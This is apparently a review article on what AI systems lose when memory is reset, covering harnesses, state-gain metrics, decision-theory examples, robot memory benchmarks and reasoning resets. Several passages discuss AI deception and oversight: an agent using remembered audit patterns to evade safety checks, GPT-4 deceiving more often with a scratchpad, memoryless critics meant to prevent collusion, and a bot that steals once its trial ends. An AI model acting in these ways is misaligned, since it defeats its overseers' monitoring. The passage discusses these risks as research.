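# What AI systems lose when persistent state is removed: which tasks suffer under resets, and what external memory restores

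## What counts as state, what a reset removes, and how the loss is measured

Persistent state in an AI system is any information the system produced or received earlier and can still use after a stated boundary, such as the end of a call, session or task. A reset removes some or all of that information at such a boundary, and an episode is the work done between two resets. Developers who build products on language models have to choose what to keep and when to clear it. A chatbot may start each conversation blank or with notes about the user. A coding agent may work for hours from one unbroken record or start afresh every few minutes. These choices affect what the system can do, what it costs to run and how easily people can supervise it. Researchers measure the effect on performance by running the same system with and without its state.

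### How a model with no memory holds a conversation

A large language model takes in text and outputs a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output depends on the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the input to that call, and some randomness in the choice of tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), writes the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. A call does not change f. Suppose a user asks for a summary, receives it, and types "make it shorter". A model that received only those three words would have nothing to shorten. Chat software handles this by resending the earlier messages as part of the new prompt, out of the user's sight.

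The same thing happens inside a single answer. The model outputs a token, the software appends it to the input, and the model runs again on the longer text. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes to itself while working out what to say or do, is useful because later steps can build on it. Providers usually cache the computation for text the model has already processed, which saves time and money but adds no information.

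The harness is the software that does this feeding back. It runs the model's tools, builds the context for each call and selects what to keep. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a harness. So whether an agent "has memory" depends largely on its harness. Two products built on the same model can differ completely in what they retain, and an experimenter can often remove state by changing a few lines of harness code, without changing the model.

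### Four places where state lives

The model's weights also store state. They hold the general knowledge learned in training, which survives every reset that an ordinary harness can perform, so a "stateless" model keeps its knowledge of grammar, chemistry and Python. A few experimental systems also update weights while they run. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, describes methods that write recent experience into small add-on sets of weights. Reading such state takes little compute, but deleting a fact from it is hard because the fact is spread across a matrix of numbers instead of stored in a single row that can be removed.

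The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. During a task it holds the request, the conversation, the results of tool calls and the reasoning so far. The model loses all of this when the call ends unless the harness sends it again. Models also don't always use what is in the window. Ding and colleagues cite findings that models underuse material in the middle of long inputs. A reset that deletes 50,000 tokens may therefore hurt performance much less than its size suggests, if the model was barely using those tokens.

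External stores are files, databases and retrieval systems outside the model that survive a reset and can supply text later. They help only when something copies the relevant text back into the context window, so even a perfect record has no effect on the system's behaviour if it is never retrieved.

The environment also holds state. A half-finished codebase is a record of earlier work, even if nobody meant it as one. An agent with a blank context can read the files, run the tests and see which ones fail. It will learn what its predecessor built, but probably not which approaches the predecessor tried and abandoned, because code shows results better than reasons. Other traces, such as a calendar reminder or a partly completed purchase, lie outside the codebase and remain after the agent's context is cleared. Ding and colleagues distinguish these from internal memory but hold that a persistent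 agent should remain accountable for them.

State that persists in the environment complicates reset experiments. A researcher who clears the context but leaves the working directory unchanged removes less state than the word "reset" implies, and will measure a smaller loss than one who also returns the directory to its original state.

### Where a reset can fall

The shortest possible episode is one call, in which the harness passes the model only the current observation. How much this lowers performance depends on how much the observation contains. A chess position holds nearly everything a player needs, while the latest message in a negotiation does not.

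A reset can also happen while the model is still reasoning about a problem. The harness stops the model after a set amount of reasoning, keeps a short piece of text, and restarts the model with the original problem plus that text. The text deliberately passed across the reset is called the carryover.

When an AI system's context window fills up, one option is compaction, which replaces the older history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. A more drastic option is discard-all, which clears all earlier tool calls and results and restarts from the original request. Ding and colleagues warn that with compaction, the summary may drop the precise identifier or date that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall.

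A longer episode may last for a session, until the user closes the conversation, or for a task. Agents and the benchmarks that test them usually reset after each task: the agent receives a job, calls its tools and returns a result, and the next job starts with no state from the previous one. Whether a system keeps state doesn't depend on how long it runs. A program can run continuously and still be stateless between requests if it clears everything after each one. A program that runs for only a minute each morning carries state over if it reads the previous day's records.

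A session may contain several tasks, or a task may contain several sessions, and both contain calls. A system can therefore keep state at one of these boundaries and lose it at another. For example, a coding agent may keep every tool result within a task but nothing between tasks. "Stateless" is too vague on its own, so any result about resets needs to be reported with the boundary where the reset happened and the places the experimenter cleared.

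### Why anyone removes state

The most obvious reason is cost. In the standard architecture, computation grows with the square of the context window's length, according to van Duijn and colleagues. Even without that quadratic growth, resending a growing history adds up. If each step of an agent's work adds 1,000 tokens and the harness sends everything back each time, the hundredth call reads 100,000 tokens and the hundred calls together read about 5 million. An agent reset before every step would read 100,000 in all. Caching lowers the bill, and a reset can also waste money if the agent has to repeat work it has no record of. But for very long-lived agents, full replay looks unworkable. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) points out that agents may eventually run for decades, too long for any foreseeable context window.

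Privacy is another reason not to keep state, since information that was never stored can't leak later or need deleting. Stored conversations can leak between users or sessions if the system doesn't enforce the separation. Deletion is also difficult, because removing a document from a search index doesn't remove what has already passed from it into summaries.

People also reset systems to clear out errors, because a mistake or an odd turn in a conversation can go on shaping later replies. In February 2023, after a week of limited release of the Bing chatbot, Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. The post suggested that this happened because long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and because the model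 sometimes mirrored the user's tone. On February 17, ten days after the unveiling according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. The post announcing the cap attributed it to confusion in very long sessions and told users that the context had to be cleared at the end of each session "so the model won't get confused".

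The press described users posting long personal conversations that had turned unsettling or rude. The episode is weak evidence about the effects of resets. Microsoft's announcement said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures indicate how few people the cap would inconvenience, but they don't measure whether the answers got better. Microsoft also loosened the cap quickly, raising it to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day the following week (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*), and to 30 and 300 by June 1 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

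The wider safety case for limiting memory is more speculative. DeChant considers agents with episodic memory, meaning records of events they took part in, and describes four dangers. An agent needs a record of what it did and what it told people it did to carry out an elaborate deception. It may retain information about its users that a housemate, a company or a government could later extract. Its behaviour becomes harder to predict, because nobody can know before deployment what its memories will contain. For example, a household robot might see its owner borrow sugar from the flat next door and later, when asked to bake, try to do the same without understanding that the owner needed permission to go in. Finally, memories of past work could reveal patterns in the timing or content of safety audits, which an agent with bad goals could use to evade the audits.

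Most of this argues by analogy with human memory. The main experiment behind the point about deception put GPT-4 in a simulation that pressured it to act illegally. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. But the scratchpad held reasoning within a single run, so the result bears more directly on reasoning traces than on memories carried from one task to another.

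DeChant still accepts that agents can have memory. A good record of what an agent did helps people monitor it and explain its actions. The record is also easier to withhold from the agent than public facts are, since an agent with internet access can look up almost anything except its own history. DeChant recommends memories that humans can interpret, that users can add or delete, that are stored in a format separable from the rest of the system, and that the agent cannot edit once they exist. An external store can meet these conditions fairly easily, while updated weights mostly cannot. A notes file that the agent keeps rewriting violates the last condition.

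*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing a task, with no need for a single agent pursuing open-ended goals. Developers normally set objectives with limits on purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects, and Drexler expects advanced systems to allow the same. In a talk at EA Global (2018), the phrase for this was "in bounded time with bounded resources". Resets are one way to enforce the time limit, though they are not central to the argument. A translation service that keeps nothing after each document has little means of carrying out a plan across documents, unless it can leave traces in its environment. One proposal from the same body of work has AI critics with no memory of earlier rounds check other systems' solutions, which makes collusion harder. In this picture, developers still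 pool what many deployed copies encounter and use it to improve the system, so experience is kept in the next version rather than in the running service.

### Measuring the loss

To find out what state does for a system, a researcher can run the system twice on the same tasks. One run keeps its state. The other, the stateless baseline, resets before each task. The difference between the two scores is the state gain:

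g = r(stateful) − r(stateless)

Here r is the score, on whatever scale the task uses. The definition comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that should improve with experience. The same number measures the loss from a reset.

Raw scores also reflect a model's baseline ability and the difficulty of the tasks, and the subtraction removes both. A strong model may score 0.7 with or without its history, while a weaker one improves from 0.3 to 0.5 by using what it has seen. The strong model has the higher raw score, but only the weaker one gained from state. Similarly, a score that rises over a sequence may mean that the system is learning or only that the later tasks are easier. Comparing the two runs task by task cancels the difficulty, because it affects both scores.

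Raw gains do not compare well across tasks, since a system that already scores 0.9 out of 1 has little room to improve. Normalised gain divides by the room available:

normalised gain = g / (r_max − r_stateless)

With a stateful score of 0.6, a stateless score of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, the gain is 0.2 and the available headroom is 0.6, so state captured 33% of what there was to capture. The idea has a precedent in education research, where an instructor can compare what a class gained with what it could have gained. It is easy to confuse with a different percentage, the fall in score relative to the stateful run. In this example the two happen to coincide, because 0.2 out of 0.6 is a third either way. Usually they do not, as these invented scores show (the maximum is 1 throughout):

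| Stateless score | Stateful score | State gain | Normalised gain | Change in score when state goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 33% | −33% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% | −50% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | −5% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −300% | +50% |

Results like the third row deserve suspicion because the denominator is tiny near the ceiling, so a difference of 0.05 that might be noise becomes half the available headroom. The last row describes a system that does worse with its history than without it. Normalised gain cannot exceed 100%, but it can fall far below zero, so one bad task can sharply lower an average over several good ones.

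The difference in score between a stateful run and a reset run can mislead if the runs differ in more than their state. The most common other difference is the token budget. A stateful run reads more text on every call, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Resets can also give an agent an unfair advantage, because an agent that clears its window and starts again may get several fresh attempts while the stateful agent gets one. Fair comparisons fix the total budget or at least report it. Ding and colleagues point to budget-matched and long-horizon results in which systems designed to learn from experience scored below a baseline with no memory.

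A model's training also affects the measured loss. Suppose a model was trained on tasks where the whole history stayed in view, and a researcher then tests it with a summary instead. Its score may drop partly because information is missing and partly because the input is unfamiliar, and subtracting one score from the other cannot separate these causes. A model trained to work from summaries might lose far less, and might do worse with the full history. The cleanest remedy is to train a version for each condition, but this is expensive, so a measured loss often describes a particular model in a particular harness and may not carry over to others.

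Some tasks don't need memory. If each question is independent of the last, or the model's weights already contain the answer, stateful and stateless runs will score about the same however good the memory system is. Asawa and colleagues therefore admit a task only if systems start well below the maximum score, the instances share structure that a system can discover, and earlier instances give feedback that helps with later ones. Most standard benchmarks don't meet these conditions because their makers deliberately chose varied, independent questions, so finding no gain on a sequence of those questions would not be evidence about the value of state.

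## Tasks with hidden information: what a system without memory cannot do

A reset hurts performance when a system needs something it saw earlier and can no longer see. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, studied this problem long before chatbots, and game theorists studied it in players who forget. Their work predicts which tasks a reset will harm and, in simple cases, exactly how much.

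### When the present is enough

The standard model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. ("State" here means the condition of the world, not the persistent state that an AI system carries.) The Markov property is the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Under this assumption, an agent that knows the current state can choose actions just as well without remembering what led to it.

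Most agents don't see the whole state of the world. In a partially observable Markov decision process they receive an observation, which may leave out something that matters. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, express the difference as an inequality:

Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, action) ≠ Pr(next observation, reward | entire history)

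The current observation is a sufficient statistic of the history if the rest of the history would not improve the agent's predictions. One frame of an Atari game is not sufficient, since it may show where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as enough.

The loss from a reset is then

loss = V*(history) − V*(current observation)

where V* is the best average score that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can reach using the information in brackets. If some carryover crosses the reset, it joins the current observation in the second term. The loss is zero whenever the observation and the carryover together are a sufficient statistic. It can also be zero when they are not, because some forgotten facts would sharpen a prediction without changing the best action. It is never negative, since an ideal agent can ignore whatever it remembers.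 A real system's state gain can still be negative, because real systems are not ideal.

Memory can recover only what the agent once observed. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the player sees only whether the last shot hit. A chart of all earlier hits and misses is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the player needs no other record of the older observations. A player who could see the ships would do better, but memory cannot supply that information.

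### The T-maze and the absent-minded driver

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a left arm and a right arm, with a reward of 1 equally likely to be in either. The agent sees a cue at the start showing which way to turn, then walks down a corridor that looks the same in either case. At the junction, an agent without memory can't tell which arm holds the reward. If it turns left with probability p, its expected score is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. An agent that remembers one bit, left or right, scores 1.

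The loss of 0.5 doesn't depend on the length of the corridor, because even a thousand steps of walking add nothing worth remembering. A very small carryover can therefore remove the loss if it contains the right bit. Language models that reason in stretches also have to choose what to carry over from one stretch to the next.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) distinguishes two versions of the maze. In the passive version, the agent sees the cue without having to look for it. In the active version, the cue is one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to step away from the goal to see it, and the benefit comes only at the end. The active maze therefore also tests credit assignment, learning that an early action caused a late reward. An agent with perfect memory could fail the active maze because it never learned to go and look at the cue.

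The absent-minded driver comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. His plan must therefore give the same instruction for both. If he continues with probability p each time, he expects

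p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

Setting the derivative, 4 − 6p, to zero gives p = 2/3 and an expected payoff of 4/3. Always continuing earns 1, always exiting earns 0, and tossing a fair coin earns 1.25. A driver who could remember passing the first exit would earn 4, which is 8/3 more than the best he can expect without memory.

Randomness helps the driver but not the agent in the T-maze. The driver needs to act differently in two situations he can't tell apart, and only a random instruction can produce both actions. The agent in the maze turns once, and choosing between left and right at random gives it no more information about where the reward is.

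The driver's reasoning on the road can also conflict with his plan. Suppose he has chosen to continue every time, which is the best plan without randomness. At an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, so leaving has an expected payoff of 2, which is more than he would get at the motel. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. But if he followed this reasoning at every intersection, he would leave at the first one and get 0. Philosophers and economists have disagreed about how to resolve this. Their dispute doesn't change the most that a plan fixed in advance can earn, which is 4/3. That is the relevant comparison for a developer who settles a system's policy before deploying it.

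Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no external memory aids. If aids were allowed, the driver could move a pebble from one pocket to the other at the first intersection and recover the entire 8/3 in lost payoff.

### How much recall can be worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, turn such examples into a general measure. For a single player who plays optimally, the value of recall is a ratio:

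value of recall = best score with perfect recall / best score without it

The value of recall is the best average payoff with perfect recall divided by the best without it. It is 2 in the T-maze and 3 for the driver. Perfect recall means that the player remembers everything it once knew, including its own actions, but learns nothing else. In another example, a forgetful player can average at most 2/3, a player with recall gets 3/2, and a player who also sees the result of a hidden chance event gets 2. The value of recall is therefore 2.25. Comparing the forgetful player with the one who sees the chance event would give 3, but that ratio would include the benefit of information the forgetful player never had.

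For a single optimal player, Berker and colleagues prove that recall can have value for only two reasons. One is absentmindedness, where the player meets the same decision more than once in a run and can't tell the occasions apart. A harness that restarts a model with an identical prompt creates this situation, because nothing in the prompt indicates which call it is. The other is chance, since the player may forget how a random event turned out. Without absentmindedness or chance, the ratio of the payoff with recall to the payoff without it is exactly 1, because a player who follows a fixed plan can work out from the plan what must have happened.

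Absentmindedness can make an easy game almost impossible to win. In the worst case, the player must choose L for the first half of n rounds and R for the second half, with a memory reset before every round. Any mistake ends the game with nothing. The player can do no better than toss a coin each time, so the chance of success is 1 in 2ⁿ. With 20 rounds this is about one in a million, while a player who kept count of the rounds would always win.

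The general bound uses a coefficient α, the chance of reaching a given outcome by choosing actions at random in the proportions that the path to it requires. The driver's way home takes one "continue" and one "exit" at indistinguishable intersections, so α is ½ × ½ = ¼. Without chance events, the value of recall is at most 1/α for the best outcome. For the driver this bound is 4, and the true value is 3.

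The loss from forgotten chance events grows more slowly. If one random event has n equally likely results and the player must act on the result after forgetting it, recall multiplies the score by at most n. In the T-maze, n = 2 and recall doubles the score, which reaches this limit. For several events in sequence, Berker and colleagues define a branching factor β that counts how the possibilities multiply. They show that when both causes are present, the maximum of β/α bounds the value of recall.

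Computing the exact value of recall is NP-hard, even with one player. Choosing which memories to restore when only a limited number are allowed is also NP-hard, even if the optimal strategy for any game can be looked up. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can pick the best memories to restore for every task, although good choices may be obvious in a particular one.

When several players interact, memory can make all of them worse off. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that offers a free trial. A bot without memory can't tell whether the trial is over, so stealing is risky because it may be caught before there is any money to take. It behaves well the whole time, and the customer can trust it. A bot with memory would behave well during the trial and steal afterwards. The customer foresees this and declines to use it, so both lose the gains from cooperating. DeChant's worry about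 agents that remember the pattern of safety audits has the same structure.

### Policies that do without memory

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a two-state example to show that performance can drop sharply when the Markov property fails. Much of the early theory of reinforcement learning assumed this property, and researchers hoped that performance would decline gradually without it. In the example, the two states look identical to the system. Action A earns a reward of R in the first state and switches the world to the second, and action B earns R in the second state and switches it back. The wrong action in either state gives a reward of −R and leaves the state unchanged.

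An agent that can see the condition earns R at every step. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once, then loses R at every later step. Choosing A or B at random averages zero per step, which is much better than always taking the same action but still R less than the agent that can see the condition. An agent that alternates A and B makes at most one mistake, but it has to remember which action it took last.

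Raising R increases the loss without limit, even when the system confuses only two conditions. This is a worst case, and it doesn't tell us how often real tasks behave this way. Michael Littman proved in the same year that finding the best fixed memoryless policy is NP-hard. Even so, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) observed in *Learning Policies with External Memory* that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks.

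Hidden information can also interfere with learning. Singh and colleagues describe two starting points that lead to the same ambiguous observation, after which only one of them reliably leads to a payoff of 2. TD(0), a common learning method, values each situation by its immediate reward and the value of the observation that follows, so it assigns the same value to both starting points, however much experience it gets.

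### Benchmarks for agents that learn from reward

*POPGym* (2023) collected 15 partially observable environments and 13 baseline memory methods so that researchers could compare the methods on the same tasks. But a test with hidden information does not necessarily measure memory. Tao and colleagues examined simulated walking robots whose positions or velocities were hidden. Agents with a recurrent network, which passes an internal summary from one step to the next, often beat memoryless agents that could see everything. The recurrent network must therefore have helped for some reason besides making up for the hidden information.

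Tao and colleagues say a benchmark should be memory improvable, meaning that agents given more information about the world should score higher when other factors are roughly equal. Their suite includes Battleship, mazes, a survival game with the player's inventory cropped out of the picture, and RockSample, in which an agent tests rocks with a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. They ran three memory-based learning methods with 30 random seeds each. The methods beat agents that saw only the current observation but scored below those given more information, so learned memory recovered only part of the loss caused by hidden information.

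### Robots with and without memory

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models often see only the current image or a few recent ones. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, built 90 simulated tasks, and in 80 of them the robot must act on a cue that disappears. They trained π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on 14 of the tasks without giving it past images, and it succeeded 21% of the time.

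Seven of those tasks require a choice between equally likely objects. A robot that handled objects perfectly but guessed which one to take would average 35.3 successes in 140 attempts, and π0.5 had 33. Random movements succeeded once in 4,500 attempts across the whole suite, so the model had clearly learned to handle objects. There was no clear sign that it used the cues, though it could have used them to some extent, since it also fumbled objects it may have chosen correctly.

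*μVLA* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison on a version of the same benchmark. The experimenters added 64 memory tokens to a robot model. These tokens are a small block of numbers that the model rewrites at each step and reads at the next. They also trained two versions of the model without memory, one on the same data in the same order and another that could always see the first image of the task. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts per task.

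| Task | No memory | Memory tokens | No memory, first image kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the cube whose colour appeared earlier (5 colours) | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pick the object whose shape and colour appeared earlier | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Move an object and then bring it back | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Push the cup that hides the ball | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Intercept a moving ball | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
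| Average | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The average state gain is 0.36, or 69% of the possible improvement, and most of it comes from the first two tasks. The memoryless robot got the cup task right 90% of the time, so something in the current view probably reveals the answer, even though the task appears to depend entirely on memory. One saved picture did as well on average as the trained memory. For the two cue tasks, that picture contains nearly all the information the robot needs from the past.

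The experimenters then replaced the contents of the memory with random noise. On the colour task, success fell from 0.94 to 0.09, the same score as the model trained without memory. On the task of bringing an object back, it fell from 0.99 to 0.21, but the model trained without memory scored 0.87, so most of this drop came from the model's training rather than from the task.

Adding memory was also not enough by itself. Training worked best when the error signal flowed back through two steps of memory, and the average score was 0.57 with either one step or eight. On 11 unfamiliar tasks that needed the same kinds of memory, the best version scored 0.23, compared with 0.07 without memory. It lost about three quarters of its recall when delays grew from five steps or fewer, as in training, to 20. As the theory predicts, memory did not help on LIBERO, a set of tasks where the robot can see everything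 relevant. A version with memory scored 96.2% there, and the original model scored 97.1%.

Physical robots show the same pattern. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave π0.6, a Physical Intelligence model, a video memory of recent seconds and a written summary of earlier events. Without memory, the robot had to guess which of four drawers held an object (25% success) and whether to add another scoop of coffee (50%). With both kinds of memory, it could do kitchen jobs lasting up to 15 minutes. Without the video memory, it could get stuck washing one plate because it couldn't tell how long it had been washing. The written summary kept track of finished steps and of doors the robot had to close. These tests used only 10 attempts per policy and task, so the rates are rough.

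Memory also let the robot learn from a failed attempt. It had to pick up chopsticks from a table at an unfamiliar height and open fridges whose doors might swing either way. Torne and colleagues trained versions with and without memory on the same human corrections. After a failure, the version with memory changed its grip or pulled from the other side, while the memoryless one tended to repeat its mistake. The hidden information here was the robot's own failed action. *Remember what you did?* (2026) tests memory of failed actions with three tracks, two of which have too much friction. The robot must find the good one without trying the same track twice.

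Giving a model more history sometimes made it perform worse. When Torne and colleagues replaced the summary with a plain log of every instruction the robot had given itself, performance dropped. The human demonstrations used in training rarely contained repeated failures, so a log with "pick up bowl" three times in a row was unfamiliar to the model. The summary left out failed attempts. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that single memory mechanisms helped on some of their 15 tasks and hurt on others, while a combination of three had the best average. Extra information would never hurt an ideal agent, so these losses come from how the models learned to use it.

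Other comparisons isolate the effect of memory less well. In *RMBench* (2026), a robot policy with memory succeeded in 22.5% of attempts at three physical tasks, compared with 5.8% for π0.5 and none for two other memoryless policies. But the policies differed in more than memory, and most of the remaining failures came from clumsy handling of blocks. Most of these tests hide information within a single task. *HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes five tasks in which a robot needs context from an earlier task, so a reset between tasks would also hurt performance.

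### Looking again

A system that has forgotten something can sometimes check again. For example, a coding agent can reopen a file, and a robot can reopen a drawer. Whether this is a worthwhile substitute for memory depends on how much time and computation the extra steps take.

If a reset wipes an agent's memory once, at the junction of a T-maze, the agent can either guess which way to turn or go back to reread the cue, provided the cue stays on the wall at the start. In a corridor of n steps, walking back and returning takes 2n steps. In Tao and colleagues' version of the maze, each step multiplies the value of the reward by a discount factor γ, so the detour multiplies it by γ²ⁿ. Guessing halves the expected value if a wrong turn gives no reward. Going back is therefore better only if γ²ⁿ is greater than ½. With γ = 0.99, this holds for corridors of up to 34 steps.

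Checking a cue also helps only if the agent can remember it long enough to use it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated agents in a T-maze where the cue was an object in a side room, and varied how likely they were to forget it. Agents with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of memory loss, agents learned to look at the object for longer, and with a 70% chance they learned to go back and look again after forgetting. Agents with no memory skipped the room and could only guess, since they would have forgotten the cue before they could use it.

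A record of where a system has searched can save steps even when the system has forgotten where the object is. Suppose the robot has forgotten which of four drawers holds the object but is allowed to keep trying. If it remembers which drawers it has searched, it needs 2.5 attempts on average. If it forgets after each attempt and picks again at random, it needs 4. It can get back to 2.5 without any internal memory by leaving the searched drawers open, because they show where it has already looked. None of this helps if the evidence no longer exists, as in a radio-monitoring task, discussed under learning from earlier tasks, where a system must remember transmitters that have stopped transmitting.

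## Resets in the middle of a single reasoning problem

The question in a maths problem contains everything the answer depends on. A reset partway through the problem removes the model's own work, such as an equation it derived or a case it ruled out. The model could redo this work from the question, but a long derivation may take thousands of tokens, and a model that had to repeat it after every reset might never finish.

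Long reasoning seems to need all its earlier text. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and it reuses earlier results, checks them and returns to earlier steps when an approach fails. Standard training also keeps the whole trace in context, so the model isn't trained to work without it. However, processing such a long context takes a lot of compute.

### Delethink

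Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tried deleting most of the trace at regular intervals. Their method, Delethink, works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to C tokens.
2. If it has not finished, the software clears the context.
3. The software builds a new prompt from the question and the last m tokens of reasoning.
4. The model continues for up to C − m new tokens, and the cycle repeats until it answers or has used I chunks.

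The software carries over the last text the model wrote, along with the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan. The model never writes a separate summary.

The most a model can think under this scheme is

total thinking = C + (I − 1)(C − m)

because the first chunk has room for C new tokens, while each later one gives up m of them to the carryover. In the main experiment C was 8K (about 8,000 tokens), m was 4K and I was 5, so the limit was 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K.

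The model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. If a chunk ends without the facts the next one needs, the reward will tend to be 0, so training encourages the model to write those facts down shortly before the reset.

Resets also prevent the attention computation, which relates each token to earlier ones, from growing quadratically with the trace's length. With resets, each token is compared with at most about C others plus the question, so the computation grows linearly. Lengthening the trace from 24K to 96K tokens multiplies the computation by 4 with resets, compared with 16 when the full trace is kept.

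Delethink reduces computation only for long traces. It has to process the carried-over tokens again at the start of each chunk, so below about 30K tokens it uses slightly more raw computation than reasoning with the full trace. At a million tokens it uses 17 times less. Aghajohari and colleagues used timings of single training steps to estimate that training a small model whose traces average roughly 94K–96K tokens would take 27 H100-months with the full trace and 7 with Delethink. An H100-month is one month's work by one Nvidia H100 chip.

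### What happened to accuracy

Aghajohari and colleagues trained one version of R1-Distill 1.5B with the full trace and another with resets, so unfamiliar input cannot explain a difference between them. R1-Distill 1.5B is a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained both versions on the same 40,000 or so competition maths problems, with a limit of 24K tokens.

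Delethink, the version with resets, scored higher than the version that kept its full trace on three sets of competition problems. It matched or slightly beat that version on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A third version, which kept its full trace but had to stop at 8K tokens, scored 5.5 points below Delethink. Delethink's later chunks therefore contributed to its score, even though the model wrote them without most of the earlier ones. In this experiment, the state gain from keeping the whole trace was zero or slightly negative.

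The researchers then raised the limit to 96K by allowing 23 chunks and trained for 150 more steps. The model reached 49% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with traces averaging 36K tokens. They lacked the resources to train a full-trace version at that length, so the accuracy comparison comes from the 24K experiment and does not directly test longer traces.

More surprisingly, resets worked on models that had never been trained with them. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three sizes of R1-Distill, averaged over 128 attempts at each question.

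| Model and test | Full trace | Full trace, told to continue | Delethink resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.3 | 24.6 | 37.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 71.8 |
| 1.5B, GPQA-Diamond | 33.9 | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| 7B, GPQA-Diamond | 50.7 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| 14B, GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 56.8 | 57.5 |

Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than better reasoning. A model that never sees more than 8K tokens has little sign of how long it has been working, and Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that it therefore stops less readily. They saw something similar in the version they had trained on full traces of up to 24K tokens. Running it with resets raised its score on the 2025 AIME by nearly 4 points, about as much as all of its reinforcement learning had.

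The middle column of the table shows results from a test of whether extra length is enough. Whenever a model finished early, the software cut off its ending, added the word "Wait" and made the model continue with the full trace still in view. On AIME 2024, as the number of forced restarts increased, the smallest model's average trace grew from about 17K tokens to 25K and its accuracy fell steadily. In one geometry problem, the model found the right answer, 113, confirmed it after two forced restarts, and changed it to 15 after the third. The control is imperfect because it reopens problems the model had finished, while Delethink continues unfinished ones. Still, it shows that extra tokens can do harm when the model uses them to rework a correct answer.

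### How much the carryover has to hold

Aghajohari and colleagues next varied m from 1K to 7K tokens, keeping chunks at 8K and adjusting their number to hold total thinking at about 44K tokens. For the R1-Distill models, accuracy hardly changed on any of the four tests, at any of the three model sizes.

Resets did more harm in other settings. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a larger model built to read up to 256K tokens at once, did better with more carryover on the AIME and on LiveCodeBench, where its traces were long. The 7B R1-Distill model also did better with a larger carryover on most tests when the chunks were cut to 4K. With 2K chunks, the R1-Distill models almost never reached an answer within the limit. Training helped the smallest model work in 2K chunks, but it still did worse than the versions with 4K and 8K chunks.

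The researchers chose crosswords as a task that might break the method. A solver has to keep track of every word already in the grid, and a word that drops out of the carryover is lost unless the model writes it again. They tested Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without training either on resets. On 7×7 grids, both models did about as well with resets as with the full trace. On 14×14 grids, their accuracy fell, but they still solved some puzzles. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, GPT-OSS solved 161 problems with resets and 159 without, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way.

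A theorem makes the difference between these tasks more precise. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, studied a model that erases parts of its reasoning as it goes. It marks the start of a piece of work, the point where the answer to that piece begins, and the end. When the end marker appears, the software deletes the work and keeps the answer:

earlier context + work + answer → earlier context + answer

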